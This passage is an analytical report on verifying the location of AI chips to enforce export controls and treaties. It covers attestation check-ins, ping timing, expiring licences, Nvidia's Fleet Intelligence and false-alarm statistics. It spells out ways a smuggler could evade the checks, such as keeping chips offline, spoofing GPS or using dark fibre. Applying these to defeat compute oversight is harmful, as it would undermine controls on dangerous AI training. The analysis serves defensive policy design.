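| Case | When chips moved, or allegedly moved | First sign on record | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | Imports from 2023 | Suspicious activity in Commerce's monitoring, 2024 | Up to two years |
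| Super Micro | At least partly in 2025 | Charges, March 2026 | Up to 15 months for the 2025 sales |
| Taiwan, B300 servers | 2025 or later | Indictment, 2026 | Less than two years |
| TSMC and Huawei | Before October 2024 | TechInsights' finding, October 2024 | Unknown, but long enough to make two million dies |
| Shipments found by C4ADS | 2023 to 2025 | C4ADS's report, September 2026 | Eight months to more than three years |

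These delays are long compared with the month that 390 H100s would need for a banned training run. Typical delays are probably even longer, because these come only from diversions that somebody discovered.

Noticing the discrepancy was also quicker than resolving it. Commerce agents checked Megaspeed in person in June 2025, but eighteen months later no public count had resolved the discrepancy. Commerce moved to blacklist the company eleven months after Bloomberg reported the discrepancy. According to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), lawmakers were by then pressing for action because of a scandal over Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom US officials suspected of spying for China.

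Nvidia says the chips were in warehouses. If so, the Megaspeed gap was a false alarm, and a full list of serial numbers could have resolved it in weeks. But officials suspect smuggling, and if they are right, whoever holds the chips has had at least a year to use them.

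## How does a chip check in, and what does silence show?

At Megaspeed, auditors had to visit warehouses to find out whether chips were missing. If chips have to check in, the owner must keep each one able to report, and the verifier only has to notice which ones are late. This makes an alarm easy to raise but harder to interpret.

### The steps of a check-in

Data centres already use attestation to confirm that their hardware is genuine. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from an industry body that writes security standards, describes the general method. A proposal called *Location Verification for AI Chips* adapts it to chips that have to show where they are. Combined with a deadline, a check-in has eight steps:

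1. During manufacture, the chip gets a private key, which is a secret number that should never leave it, and a matching public key, which anyone may see. The chip signs messages with the private key, and others check the signatures with the public one.
2. The maker issues a certificate, a signed statement that this public key belongs to a genuine chip. Otherwise a smuggler could make up a key on a laptop and present it as an H100's.
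3. The maker or seller enters the chip in the registry, with its owner and declared place.
4. Once the chip is running, the owner connects it to one of the verifier's servers. Most AI chips can't run the procedure themselves, so an ordinary processor (a CPU) in the same server passes the messages on. The owner also has to let them through the data centre's firewall, which would normally block them.
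5. The verifier's server sends a challenge, which is a random number that it has never used before.
6. The chip signs a reply containing the challenge and a description of its own state, such as its firmware version.
7. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate, the chip's state against a list of approved versions, and its identity against the registry.
8. The verifier records the date and sets the next deadline.

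The random challenge stops the owner from reusing an old reply. Without it, someone could record a chip's reply in March, ship the chip to Shenzhen and send the recording in April. A 128-bit challenge has more than 10³⁸ possible values, so nobody can collect the replies to all of them in advance.

The CPU in step 4 is a weak point. If it could copy the AI chip's credentials, a server in Malaysia could keep answering for a chip that had left. *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes that the CPU only be able to relay messages the chip has signed. The arrangement works only if the chip's private key stays secret, because anyone who copies the key can answer for the chip from anywhere.

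A chip triggers an alarm if it stays silent past its check-in deadline and any grace period. Suppose chips must check in every 30 days, with a 14-day grace period. A chip that checks in on 1 March is due again on 31 March, and the alarm comes on 14 April if it stays silent. The detection delay is 43 days if a thief takes the chip on 2 March, and 15 days if the thief takes it on 30 March. A thief who took 390 H100s just after they checked in would therefore have time for the banned training run before the alarm.

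More frequent check-ins would add little network traffic, since the messages are short. With daily check-ins and the same grace period, the alarm would come 14 or 15 days after the theft. Nearly all of that delay is the grace period, and how short it can be depends on how often chips that haven't been stolen stop responding.

### The list of chips that ought to answer

The verifier finds missing chips by taking the list of registered chips and crossing off those that have checked in. Suppose a factory makes 1,005 chips but registers only 1,000, and 990 of those 1,000 check in. The verifier will look for the other ten registered chips, but the silence of the five unregistered ones will never cause an alarm.

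If the maker has to report every certificate it issues, the verifier can look for unregistered chips by comparing the certificates with the registry and with the factory's count of working dies. The verifier would also notice a chip with a genuine certificate but no registry entry if anyone let it check in. But a maker that wanted to hide chips could leave their certificates out of its reports. The registry is therefore only as complete as the factory counts it relies on, so a verifier who chooses check-ins still has to count chips once, at the start.

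Mobile phone networks keep a comparable list of stolen phones. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes it in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier paper with the same title as the proposal above. Every phone has its own number, and a network can refuse any phone whose number is on the list. Blocking works because a stolen phone is of little use without a network. But a stolen AI chip can train a model with no outside connection, so its holder loses nothing by keeping it silent.

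### Timing the reply

A valid signature shows which chip replied but not where it is. Ping-based location verification adds a limit on the distance. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond (ms), and a message has to travel both ways, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip that replies within 1 ms is at most 100 km from the server. One that takes 10 ms could be up to 1,000 km away.

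Suppose a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, is 30 km from one of the verifier's servers in Singapore, and its chips reply in 1 ms. If someone moves them to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, the fastest possible reply over fibre takes 26 ms. Changing the chips' internet addresses or sending their traffic through a private network won't hide the move, because detours only add delay.

Timing can show that a chip is near a server, but not that it is far away, because a reply that takes 30 ms could come from Shenzhen or from Johor over a congested line. The rule therefore has to put the burden of proof on the owner. If a chip never replies quickly, its location is unproven, even if its signatures are all valid.

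*Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests timing about 20 round trips in a row and using the fastest, because congestion can only lengthen a trip. Timing replies to several servers narrows the area further. For example, Singapore and Kuala Lumpur are about 310 km apart. If a chip replies to a server in each city within 2 ms, it is within 200 km of both, which leaves a lens-shaped area about 90 km wide along the line between the cities.

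The AI chip itself must also sign the timed reply, because if the CPU answers the ping alone, the AI chip could be anywhere. But signing takes time, and each millisecond adds 100 km to the distance limit unless the verifier knows the shortest time the chip could take to sign and subtracts it.

Real cables bend and routers add delays, so the speed of light gives a generous limit. *Location Verification for AI Chips* would set a tighter one from experience. Servers at known places would time messages to each other, and the verifier would draw a curve that puts about 95 per cent of the measured distances within the limit for their delay. The areas get smaller, but there are two drawbacks:

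- Roughly one measurement in twenty would wrongly exclude an honest chip's true location. The proposal would therefore compare measurements over hours or days and flag a chip only if the suspicious readings persist.
- The curve describes ordinary internet traffic. IAPS warns that someone with dark fibre, a private cable without other traffic, could reply faster than the curve expects and so appear closer.

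A radio link, unlike dark fibre, could let a chip be farther away than the limit based on the speed of light in fibre, because radio waves travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond. A cautious verifier would therefore allow 150 km for each millisecond of round trip instead of 100.

### How precise is precise enough?

*Location Verification for AI Chips* cites experiments that used 80 servers in Europe and 450 in the United States to locate machines to within about 100 km. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best.

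That is usually good enough for export controls, where the verifier only needs to know that a chip is not in a forbidden country. IAPS treats this problem as separate from, and easier than, locating a chip anywhere in the world, and thinks the feature is probably worth adding as soon as possible. It estimated that a software system of this kind would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The check is harder near some borders. Taipei is only about 250 km from the Chinese city of Fuzhou, so a server in Taipei would need a reply within 2.5 ms to rule Fuzhou out. *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends placing servers more densely near such borders, perhaps supplemented by secure satellite positioning.

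A treaty that confines chips to declared sites needs much more precision than this. If a government moved 390 chips from a declared data centre to a secret one 20 km away, the chips could still reply well within the permitted time. IAPS notes that a sudden change in a chip's usual reply time may show that someone has moved it, but a new cable route can cause the same change. Measurements may also be less precise within China, where state internet filtering and network layout can add delays. Ping-based location therefore suits a verifier looking for smugglers much better than one who suspects the chips' host government.

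### What a reply can hide, and what silence can mean

Neither a reply nor a silence has only one explanation:

| What the verifier sees | Innocent explanation | Violation that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | The chip is broken, in storage or disconnected | Someone has diverted the chip and keeps it offline |
| A valid but slow reply | The network is congested or the route is indirect | The chip is in another country |
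| A valid and quick reply | The chip is where it should be | The chip is at a secret site nearby, or its user is breaking the rules |
| A valid signature, but unapproved firmware | The owner has put off an update | The owner has altered the firmware to cheat |

A quick reply also doesn't show who is using the chip. Megaspeed legally rented chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, and those chips would have passed every location test. A reply doesn't show what the chip did between check-ins either. An owner could disconnect a cluster, use it for a forbidden training run and reconnect it before the deadline. Frequent check-ins at times the verifier chooses would make this harder.

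The right follow-up depends on why a chip has gone silent. An owner can hand over a broken chip, or unpack a stored one and let it check in. A disconnected chip is harder to check, because some data centres keep their machines off the internet for security, and their owners may refuse to make an exception. *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes that owners report when they sell a chip, retire it or take it offline for another legitimate reason. These reports would prevent many needless alarms, but a thief could file them too. A false report that a chip is "in storage" can explain away a missing chip as easily as a false "in transit" entry can in a chip balance. Each report should therefore carry an end date, and the verifier should be free to ask for the chip.

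IAPS says regulators should investigate chips that have stopped reporting and chips that report impossible locations, such as the middle of the Pacific. An impossible location is much stronger evidence of tampering than silence, so a careful smuggler would rather disconnect a chip than forge its replies.

### Licences that expire

The Trusted Computing Group points out that attestation has no effect if the verifier stores the results where nobody looks. The verifier needs something to grant or withhold, which for chips could be permission to run. Petrie (2024) describes licences that expire, so a chip stops working or slows down if its owner doesn't renew its licence.

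In such a scheme, the regulator signs a licence for one chip, with a limit on how long or how much it may run. The owner loads the licence onto the chip, which checks the regulator's signature and works until it reaches the limit. The owner can deliver the next licence as a file, so the chip does not need a permanent internet connection. The limit could be a date or, as in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a number of operations. A limit on operations is probably harder to cheat, because an owner may be able to turn back a clock.

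Licences have to be short to be useful. At the speed assumed in the treaty draft's figures, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 2.6 × 10²¹ in 30 days. Someone who stole 390 H100s just after they had received 30-day licences could perform about 10²⁴ operations before the licences ran out, enough to complete the banned training run. With seven-day licences, the thief would need about 1,670 chips.

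A chip's silence is much less worrying if the chip needs a licence that expires. The verifier still cannot tell whether the chip is broken or stolen, but either way it cannot train a model after the licence runs out, unless somebody has defeated the lock. With ordinary check-ins, a missed one only gives the verifier a reason to start looking, and a hidden chip keeps working in the meantime.

IAPS mentions a milder version, which would slow the connections between chips until the owner has explained the problem. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data constantly, so this would hamper a big training run while leaving each chip usable for smaller jobs.

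The drawback is that the system's mistakes can harm honest owners. If the regulator's servers failed for longer than the licences had left to run, lawful data centres would shut down. Mistakes can do harm even without licences. Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad attestation signal can wrongly condemn hardware worth millions, and that the largest AI computers have almost no spare parts. *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes adding automatic slowdowns or shutdowns only after thorough tests of the system's accuracy and security.

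### Which methods met CSET's criteria?

Timing is only one way to locate a chip. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) assessed location verification as a tool for enforcing American export controls. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, explained the results in an interview, Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). They compared five kinds of method:

- physical inspections
- inspections by mail
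- inspections by video
- inventory management software
- geolocation, by satellite positioning (GPS), by the networks a chip connects to, or by ping

CSET assessed whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. By its assessment, only physical inspections and ping-based location currently meet all four criteria. The others fall short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. That counts against inspections by mail, the category closest to Avellar and Grunewald's idea that owners could send chips to an American embassy.

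GPS can place a device to within a few metres, while IAPS gives a range of 10 to 1,000 km for timing. But GPS relies on the device to report its own position, and IAPS notes that equipment costing about $200 can feed the device a false one. Cheating the timing method takes resources that few smugglers have. GPS also works poorly indoors, where data centres keep their chips.

CSET recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, at first accept any method that meets the four criteria. CSET's cost simulations favoured ping-based location, supplemented by follow-up inspections. Feldgoise does not expect these measures to stop smuggling completely. Location checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, though nobody knows how many smugglers the extra cost would deter.

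### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The nearest thing to a working check-in system is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. As of December 2025, Nvidia had shown the system's location feature only in private demonstrations, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025). An Nvidia official said the feature would estimate a chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia-run servers. It was then planned as an optional update.

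Fleet Intelligence is now generally available and free. Nvidia says customers install a small program on their servers that sends data about the chips to Nvidia's cloud service. Another Nvidia service uses attestation to check that each chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration.

The attestation part covers only Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and leaves out Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. The hardware does not seem to be the obstacle, because Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the procedure for a single chip as identical on Hopper and Blackwell. Extending the service to Hopper would cover many of the chips smuggled before 2025, but only if someone could get their current holders to install it.

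According to Nvidia, the specialist cloud companies abroad that will have to use Fleet Intelligence will verify the identity and location of their chips with it for BIS audits. The system covered more than 100,000 chips when Nvidia announced the requirement on 30 November 2026. That is fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported, and less than 2 per cent of the 5.4 million that Morgan Stanley thought Nvidia could ship in 2026.

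As Voltgrid News points out, Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which generations it covers, or what happens to a company that refuses. Those details will determine whether a chip's silence has any consequences. The requirement also does not cover server assemblers, the other main route for smugglers.

Some buyers have a reason to cooperate. New American rules from November 2026 require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would certainly adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers get approval. IAPS had also suggested in 2024 that governments would have less need to restrict sales to whole countries if chips could show where they are.

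### The Chip Security Act

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Rehman quotes its main requirement, which would give the Commerce Department a year after the Act becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

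The Act might not lead to check-ins, since Commerce may choose periodic inspections instead of ping-based location. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a site could prepare for them, and that a year is too long to wait. But Commerce could act before the one-year limit.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, also called the tracking mandates "new" and "untested" when it questioned their feasibility in March 2026. But Representative Foster told MIT Technology Review that he recalled Nvidia's staff reacting in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to a summary of the interview in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this.

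Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a cosponsor of the bill. Fleet Intelligence is better evidence, because a company that is making location checks a condition for its customers is unlikely to think they are impossible. The bill also requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law. The association has a stronger case on "untested", because nobody has shown publicly how well location checks work on thousands of chips whose owners are trying to cheat.

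The annual defence bill that would carry the Act would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict chipmaking equipment. Senator Scott had not signalled support for the three measures before December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that leaders in both chambers had already agreed to include them, that Scott's was the last approval needed, and that Congress might release the text within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law if it stays in the text.

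Foster wants to go further, and plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips.

### Backdoors and suspicion in Beijing

A function that lets outsiders query or disable a chip could also help an attacker. In August 2025 Nvidia argued that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because these would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). China's main cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could give the United States access to secure systems, and Nvidia denies that they could. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Beijing also denounced the three measures for the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains.

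One reply is that location checks need not reveal much. IAPS says the methods it discusses would let owners prove roughly where their chips are, but would not allow invasive monitoring without the owners' cooperation. TRT World reports that security specialists think designers can build such checks without weakening the chip or exposing customers' data. Nvidia has also made its Fleet Intelligence software open source, so customers can inspect it before installing it.

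These replies work well for a bare ping, which reveals a distance and a signature, but less well for Fleet Intelligence as a whole, which also sends Nvidia data on the health and inventory of a customer's chips. They hardly answer the objection to expiring licences, because a licence is a remote off switch by design, and anyone who gained control of the licensing system could stop every chip that depends on it.

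In a treaty between rivals, some of this distrust is about who runs the servers. *Location Verification for AI Chips* favours a method that stays accurate even if an adversary controls some of the servers, so the United States and China could each run part of the network without trusting all of it. Sharing control of licences is harder. A government that can refuse to renew them can shut down the other's data centres during a crisis, but if renewal is automatic, the licences no longer restrict anyone's use of the chips.

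## How often would an honest chip fall silent?

A verifier can keep the grace period short only if few honest chips stay silent for long. Companies publish a fair amount about how often their chips fail, because one failure can stop a training run on thousands of chips. They publish much less about how long a failed chip stays off.

### One chip, one server or a whole site

A single hardware fault often takes several chips offline. An H100 server has over 100 replaceable parts, and when one fails, all eight of the server's chips go offline (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *HardwareDx*, describes Google's repair system. Google runs tests that take many hours, a program picks the most likely fault, a technician reseats or swaps the part, and the tests start again.

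Causes other than chip failure can silence a whole site. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports eight system-wide outages in 855 days on Delta, an American supercomputer with 1,168 Nvidia chips. Three came from network problems, two from file system errors, two from maintenance and one from a tornado that disturbed the power supply.

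Network faults can also cut off a single server or a rack. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), 0.057 per cent of the links between Alibaba's servers and their rack switches fail each month, and 0.051 per cent of those switches have a critical error or crash.

| Cause | What falls silent | How often | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip or memory fault | A chip or its server | Once per 30,000 to 83,000 chip-hours in Meta's large clusters | Minutes after a restart; days to weeks if a part needs replacing |
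| Repair | A server | After faults that a restart doesn't fix | Many hours for each round of tests |
| Network fault | A server, a rack or a site | Three system-wide outages at Delta in 855 days | No published figure |
| Power cut | A site | One at Delta in 855 days | No published figure |
| Software update or maintenance | A server or a site | Two system-wide outages at Delta in 855 days | Up to 48 hours to clear and restart a Delta server |
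| Isolated network | A site | No published figure | Permanently |
| Spare stock | A batch of chips | About a fifth of all computing power bought | About three months for new chips |
| Resale | A batch of chips | No published figure | Until the buyer installs them |

Spare stock is by far the largest cause. If a fifth of chips are sp
are, as Epoch AI estimates, a million chips would include about 200,000 silent ones. Check-ins are useless unless owners declare their stored chips separately, so that inspectors can count them. The calculations below assume that owners do this and that isolated sites have a separate arrangement, so they cover only chip failures.

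### How often hardware fails

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) estimates one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 hours a chip runs. The figure comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model in 2024, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. A million chips run for a total of 24 million hours a day, so at that rate they would have 480 failures a day.

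Newer figures from large clusters are similar. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a Meta training job on about 32,000 chips. With eight chips to a server, that is one per 83,000 chip-hours. For 100,000 chips, they expect a failure every 18 minutes, or one per 30,000 chip-hours. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one failure every 30 minutes for a cluster of that size, or one per 50,000 chip-hours, which matches the Llama 3 figure.

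Fault rates vary more among smaller clusters. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports 21 faults in three months on a Japanese cluster of about 800 H100s. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports 58 incidents in a year on 128 V100s, an Nvidia model from 2017. *SIGMA* (2025) reports an average of 5.52 disruptions a day on just over 1,600 newly introduced accelerators.

| Source | Chips | Chip-hours per failure | Failures a day in a million chips |
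|---|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues | 32,000 at Meta | 83,000 | 290 |
| *SAKURAONE* | 800 H100s | 82,000 | 290 |
| Cankaya and colleagues | 16,384 H100s at Meta | 50,000 | 480 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | 100,000 at Meta (estimate) | 30,000 | 800 |
| *DumpsterCluster* | 128 old V100s | 19,000 | 1,240 |
| *SIGMA* | 1,600 new accelerators | 7,000 | 3,450 |

The rate also changes over time within a cluster. Of the 21 faults in Japan, 13 came in the first month, five in the second and three in the third. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of chips whose operators cut its daily failure rate from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent by fixing recurring faults.

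Most of these failures would never cause an alarm. They interrupt work, but some come from software bugs or wrong results on chips that could still answer a challenge, and many others end with a restart. *Leto* (2026) cites two studies in which restarting the job on the same hardware fixed 22.7 per cent of failures at ByteDance and 73 per cent on a cluster of 256 chips. At Delta, a failed server was out of service for 0.3 hours on average.

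### Alarms from a million chips

Suppose, for illustration, that one failure in a hundred leaves a chip silent past the grace period. A million chips would then cause 4.8 false alarms a day, or 144 in a 30-day month. If the failures are independent, the monthly count has a standard deviation of 12, the square root of 144.

A sudden loss of 5,000 chips would be obvious, at more than 400 standard deviations, but it could have an innocent cause, such as a power failure across a whole site. If the million chips were spread over 200 sites of 5,000, and each site had outages as often as Delta, about two sites would go offline every day. Nearly all of them should be back online before a 14-day grace period ends. A site that is still offline after that is worth visiting, because one visit can resolve all 5,000 alarms.

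A steady loss is harder to see. If a thief takes 50 chips a month and keeps them offline, the verifier gets 194 alarms a month instead of 144, which is about four standard deviations above normal. If the limit is 172 alarms, honest failures alone would exceed it in about 1 per cent of months, while the theft would have about a 94 per cent chance of pushing the count over it in the first month. That is early enough to be useful, since at this pace the thief needs almost eight months to collect the 390 H100s for a month-long banned training run.

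This works only if the verifier knows the normal failure rate. An owner could explain the extra 50 alarms by saying that the chips fail once per 37,000 chip-hours instead of once per 50,000, and Meta's figures range from 30,000 to 83,000. If the verifier's estimate of the normal number of alarms has a standard error of 20 per cent, the limit has to rise to about 217 alarms to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an honest owner at 1 per cent. The chance of catching the thief in a given month then falls from 94 to about 24 per cent. Waiting for more data doesn't help much, because the same error in the estimated rate affects every month.

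Cankaya and colleagues also worry that the owner of a monitored data centre, who controls when its hardware "fails", could time fake failures to send out secret messages. They suggest screening for suspicious failure rates, which again requires knowing the normal rate.

The one-in-a-hundred assumption is also probably too low. It implies that only 0.18 per cent of chips a year stay silent past the grace period. The American supercomputing centre mentioned earlier replaced 0.45 per cent of its chips a year, or 375 a month per million. A loss of 50 would then be 2.6 standard deviations. In the Japanese cluster, three of the 21 faults needed a replacement part from the vendor, which took days to weeks. At that rate a million chips would have 1,250 such faults a month, and a loss of 50 would be only 1.4 standard deviations. The old V100 cluster replaced eight failed parts in a year, equivalent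 to 5,200 a month per million. All three estimates are based on a handful of replacements, and some of those parts weren't AI chips, but all three are above 144 alarms a month.

Failures that silence whole servers make a theft harder to detect. If each of the 144 long failures took eight chips offline, 1,152 chips would be silent, with a standard deviation of 96. A theft of 50 chips would be hard to distinguish from that variation. The owner could reduce the number of silent chips by moving the seven working chips to another server, or by starting the broken server long enough for them to check in.

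A verifier can narrow the normal range by comparing chips of the same model and age at different owners, and by using each server's failure history. *Don't Predict, Prioritize* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2026) ranked servers by risk from such histories, and 64 per cent of later failures fell in the top 5 per cent of the ranking. One server in *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) lost contact with a chip three times in ten months. A silent chip in a machine like that is probably broken, so a verifier has more reason to investigate a run of silent chips in machines with clean records. But a thief who knows the ranking could avoid suspicion by stealing from the worst machines.

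### What is the chance that one silent chip has been diverted?

An honest chip would rarely cause an alarm. With 144 false alarms a month, only about one honest chip in 7,000 does so. It is tempting to conclude that a silent chip has almost certainly been stolen, but that depends on how common theft is:

chance of diversion = diverted silent chips ÷ (diverted silent chips + honest silent chips)

Suppose thieves take ten of the million chips in a month and keep them offline. The verifier gets 154 alarms, of which ten are real, so the chance that a given silent chip has been stolen is 10 ÷ 154, or 6.5 per cent. If they take 50, the chance is 26 per cent.

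If smuggling continued at its 2025 rate and the smugglers kept their chips offline, by contrast, about 90 per cent of silent chips would be diverted ones. Epoch AI estimates that 280,000 chips were smuggled that year, and CSIS puts the total in the United States and China at about 19 million, which works out to roughly 1,200 smuggled chips a month per million. An alarm would therefore be strong evidence of diversion when check-ins begin, but would become weaker evidence as smugglers gave up.

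### Producing the dead chip

The verifier can avoid most of this uncertainty by requiring the owner to hand over any chip that stays silent, which the owner can do if the chip died but not if it was stolen. In the steady theft example above, owners could hand over 144 of the 194 chips, and the other 50 would be missing whatever the normal failure rate is.

Even an imperfect rule would help a lot. Suppose honest owners produce 95 per cent of their silent chips within a week, and the rest are lost in the post or stuck in a repair depot. In the example with ten thefts, about seven honest chips would remain unexplained alongside the ten stolen ones. The chance that any one of these unexplained chips was stolen would be 58 per cent, up from 6.5 per cent without the rule.

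The main burden is inspection. At 144 chips a month, inspectors would examine about 1,700 a year, which would take two people at Shavit's pace of 1,000 chips per inspector a year. At 1,250 a month, it would take 15. The number of chips could be much higher. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5 per cent a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If all the failed parts were AI chips, inspectors would see 20,000 to 50,000 a month. Since many broken parts go back to the maker anyway, it would be cheaper to put inspectors in the makers' repair depots than to send them to every data centre. The rule would also add about a week to the detection delay, and owners would have to store broken chips they might otherwise throw away.

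A dead chip can't sign a message, so a thief could present a replica as a broken chip. Inspectors would have to read the number burned into the chip itself and, in doubtful cases, ask the maker to examine it. Each dead chip can close only its own entry in the registry, so a thief couldn't use a box of old broken chips to account for stolen ones.

### Choosing a grace period

A longer grace period gives owners more time to repair their chips, and gives thieves more time to use stolen ones. No public data show how many chips are still silent after one, two or three weeks. Suppose 144 a month are silent after 14 days, as above, and that each extra week halves the number. With daily check-ins, the alarm comes at most a day after the grace period would suggest:

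| Grace period | False alarms a month | Longest delay | H100s that could finish the banned run before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 288 | 8 days | 1,460 |
| 14 days | 144 | 15 days | 780 |
| 21 days | 72 | 22 days | 530 |
| 28 days | 36 | 29 days | 400 |

A long grace period is better against a slow theft, but a short one is better against a large, sudden theft, when a few extra days are enough to finish a training run. With a 28-day grace period, a loss of 50 chips a month would be about eight standard deviations above normal, and the thief would gain only two extra weeks. A verifier could use both by sending the owner an automatic query after three days and an inspector after 14, or sooner for large groups of silent chips.

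Data centre operators face a similar choice between false alerts and missed faults when they try to predict failures. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at ByteDance of a warning system that raises an alert only if several recent readings look bad. For one type of memory fault, this rule raised the share of alerts that were correct from 29 to 61 per cent but cut the share of faults caught from 69 to 42 per cent. ByteDance chose settings with few false alerts for daily use, because each alert can mean moving work to other machines and inspecting the chip by hand. A verifier trying to stop a banned training run might accept more false alerts, since a missed diversion could do far more harm than an unnecessary visit.

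### Fishing vessels that stop signalling

Ship tracking is the best real example of monitoring by silence. Many ships carry an automatic identification system (AIS), a radio that broadcasts the ship's identity and position to prevent collisions. Satellites pick up these broadcasts, so researchers can see when a ship's signals stop arriving. *Detecting suspicious activities at sea based on anomalies in Automatic Identification Systems* (Ford, Peel and colleagues, 2018) gives three reasons for gaps: too many ships transmitting in one area, poor equipment, and crews switching the radio off.

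Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, tried to pick out the deliberate gaps in 3.7 billion messages that fishing vessels sent between 2017 and 2019. They first discarded gaps that they couldn't judge well:

- gaps shorter than 12 hours, when there might simply have been too few satellites overhead
- gaps within 50 nautical miles of shore, where signals interfere with each other
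- gaps in areas where satellites receive no more than ten messages a day from a typical vessel

They then counted a gap as deliberate only if the vessel had sent at least 14 messages in the 12 hours before it, because a radio that was working well and suddenly stopped had probably been switched off. On a test set of gaps with known causes, this rule wrongly flagged 3.72 per cent of the unintentional gaps, and 86 per cent of the gaps it flagged were deliberate. In the full data it found 55,368 suspected cases, which hid up to 6 per cent of the vessels' activity.

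Their published scores also imply that the rule caught only about half of the deliberate gaps. The 86 per cent depends on the share of gaps that were deliberate, which must have been roughly a third in the test set. If only one gap in a hundred were deliberate, the same rule would be right about 11 per cent of the time when it flagged a gap as deliberate.

The method would probably work less well for chips, because honest chips often answer normally until the moment they fail. A verifier that treated sudden silence as suspicious would flag those chips too. Ma and colleagues found that the timing of major chip failures, including those in which a server suddenly loses contact with a chip, is inherently hard to predict from monitoring data. Sun and colleagues had more success with some types of fault. Their system typically gave 17 to 36 hours' warning of the faults it caught, but it missed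 many.

Deliberate silence isn't always illegal either. Welch and colleagues found that crews seemed to switch off their transponders when near pirates, or to hide good fishing grounds from competitors. They could not confirm which of the gaps were illegal. A chip verifier is better placed to investigate a gap because it can ask to see the chip.

Later studies of ships support two of the rules suggested above. In *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific*, crews deliberately caused only 11 to 16 per cent of the unseen activity, and most of the rest had technical causes such as poor satellite coverage. That is a reason to look for innocent explanations first. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026) compares each gap with the vessel's usual reporting interval and checks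 whether other vessels went quiet at the same time. An isolated gap may come from one faulty receiver, while many simultaneous gaps suggest interference across a region. A chip verifier could use the same checks to tell a broken server from a site-wide outage.

Ships in port resemble chips in storage. *High-Resolution Mapping of Port Dynamics from Open-Access AIS Data in Tokyo Bay* (2026) found that some vessels appear to switch off their transmitters while moored, although the rules require them to keep transmitting. This made it hard to tell whether a silent vessel had left the bay or was still moored.

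Some ships never transmit, and researchers can find those only by other means. *Maritime Activities Observed Through Open-Access Positioning Data* (2025) compares satellite images with AIS records and estimates that 21 per cent of vessels in its Baltic study area were untracked. These vessels are like chips that never entered the registry, except that satellites can photograph ships but not chips.

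## Which method detects a diversion sooner, and with fewer false alarms?

When someone takes chips out of a data centre, missed check-ins will usually raise an alarm before a count does. When chips disappear on the way to a data centre, a count will usually detect the loss first. If the chips never entered the registry, only a count can reveal them.

Suppose a country has a million H100s and someone diverts 5,000 of them, or one in 200. The intervals below are illustrative and don't come from any existing rule, unless a source is named.

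### How long each alarm takes

Suppose chips check in once a week, with a 14-day grace period. The alarm then comes 14 to 21 days after a theft, or 17.5 days on average.

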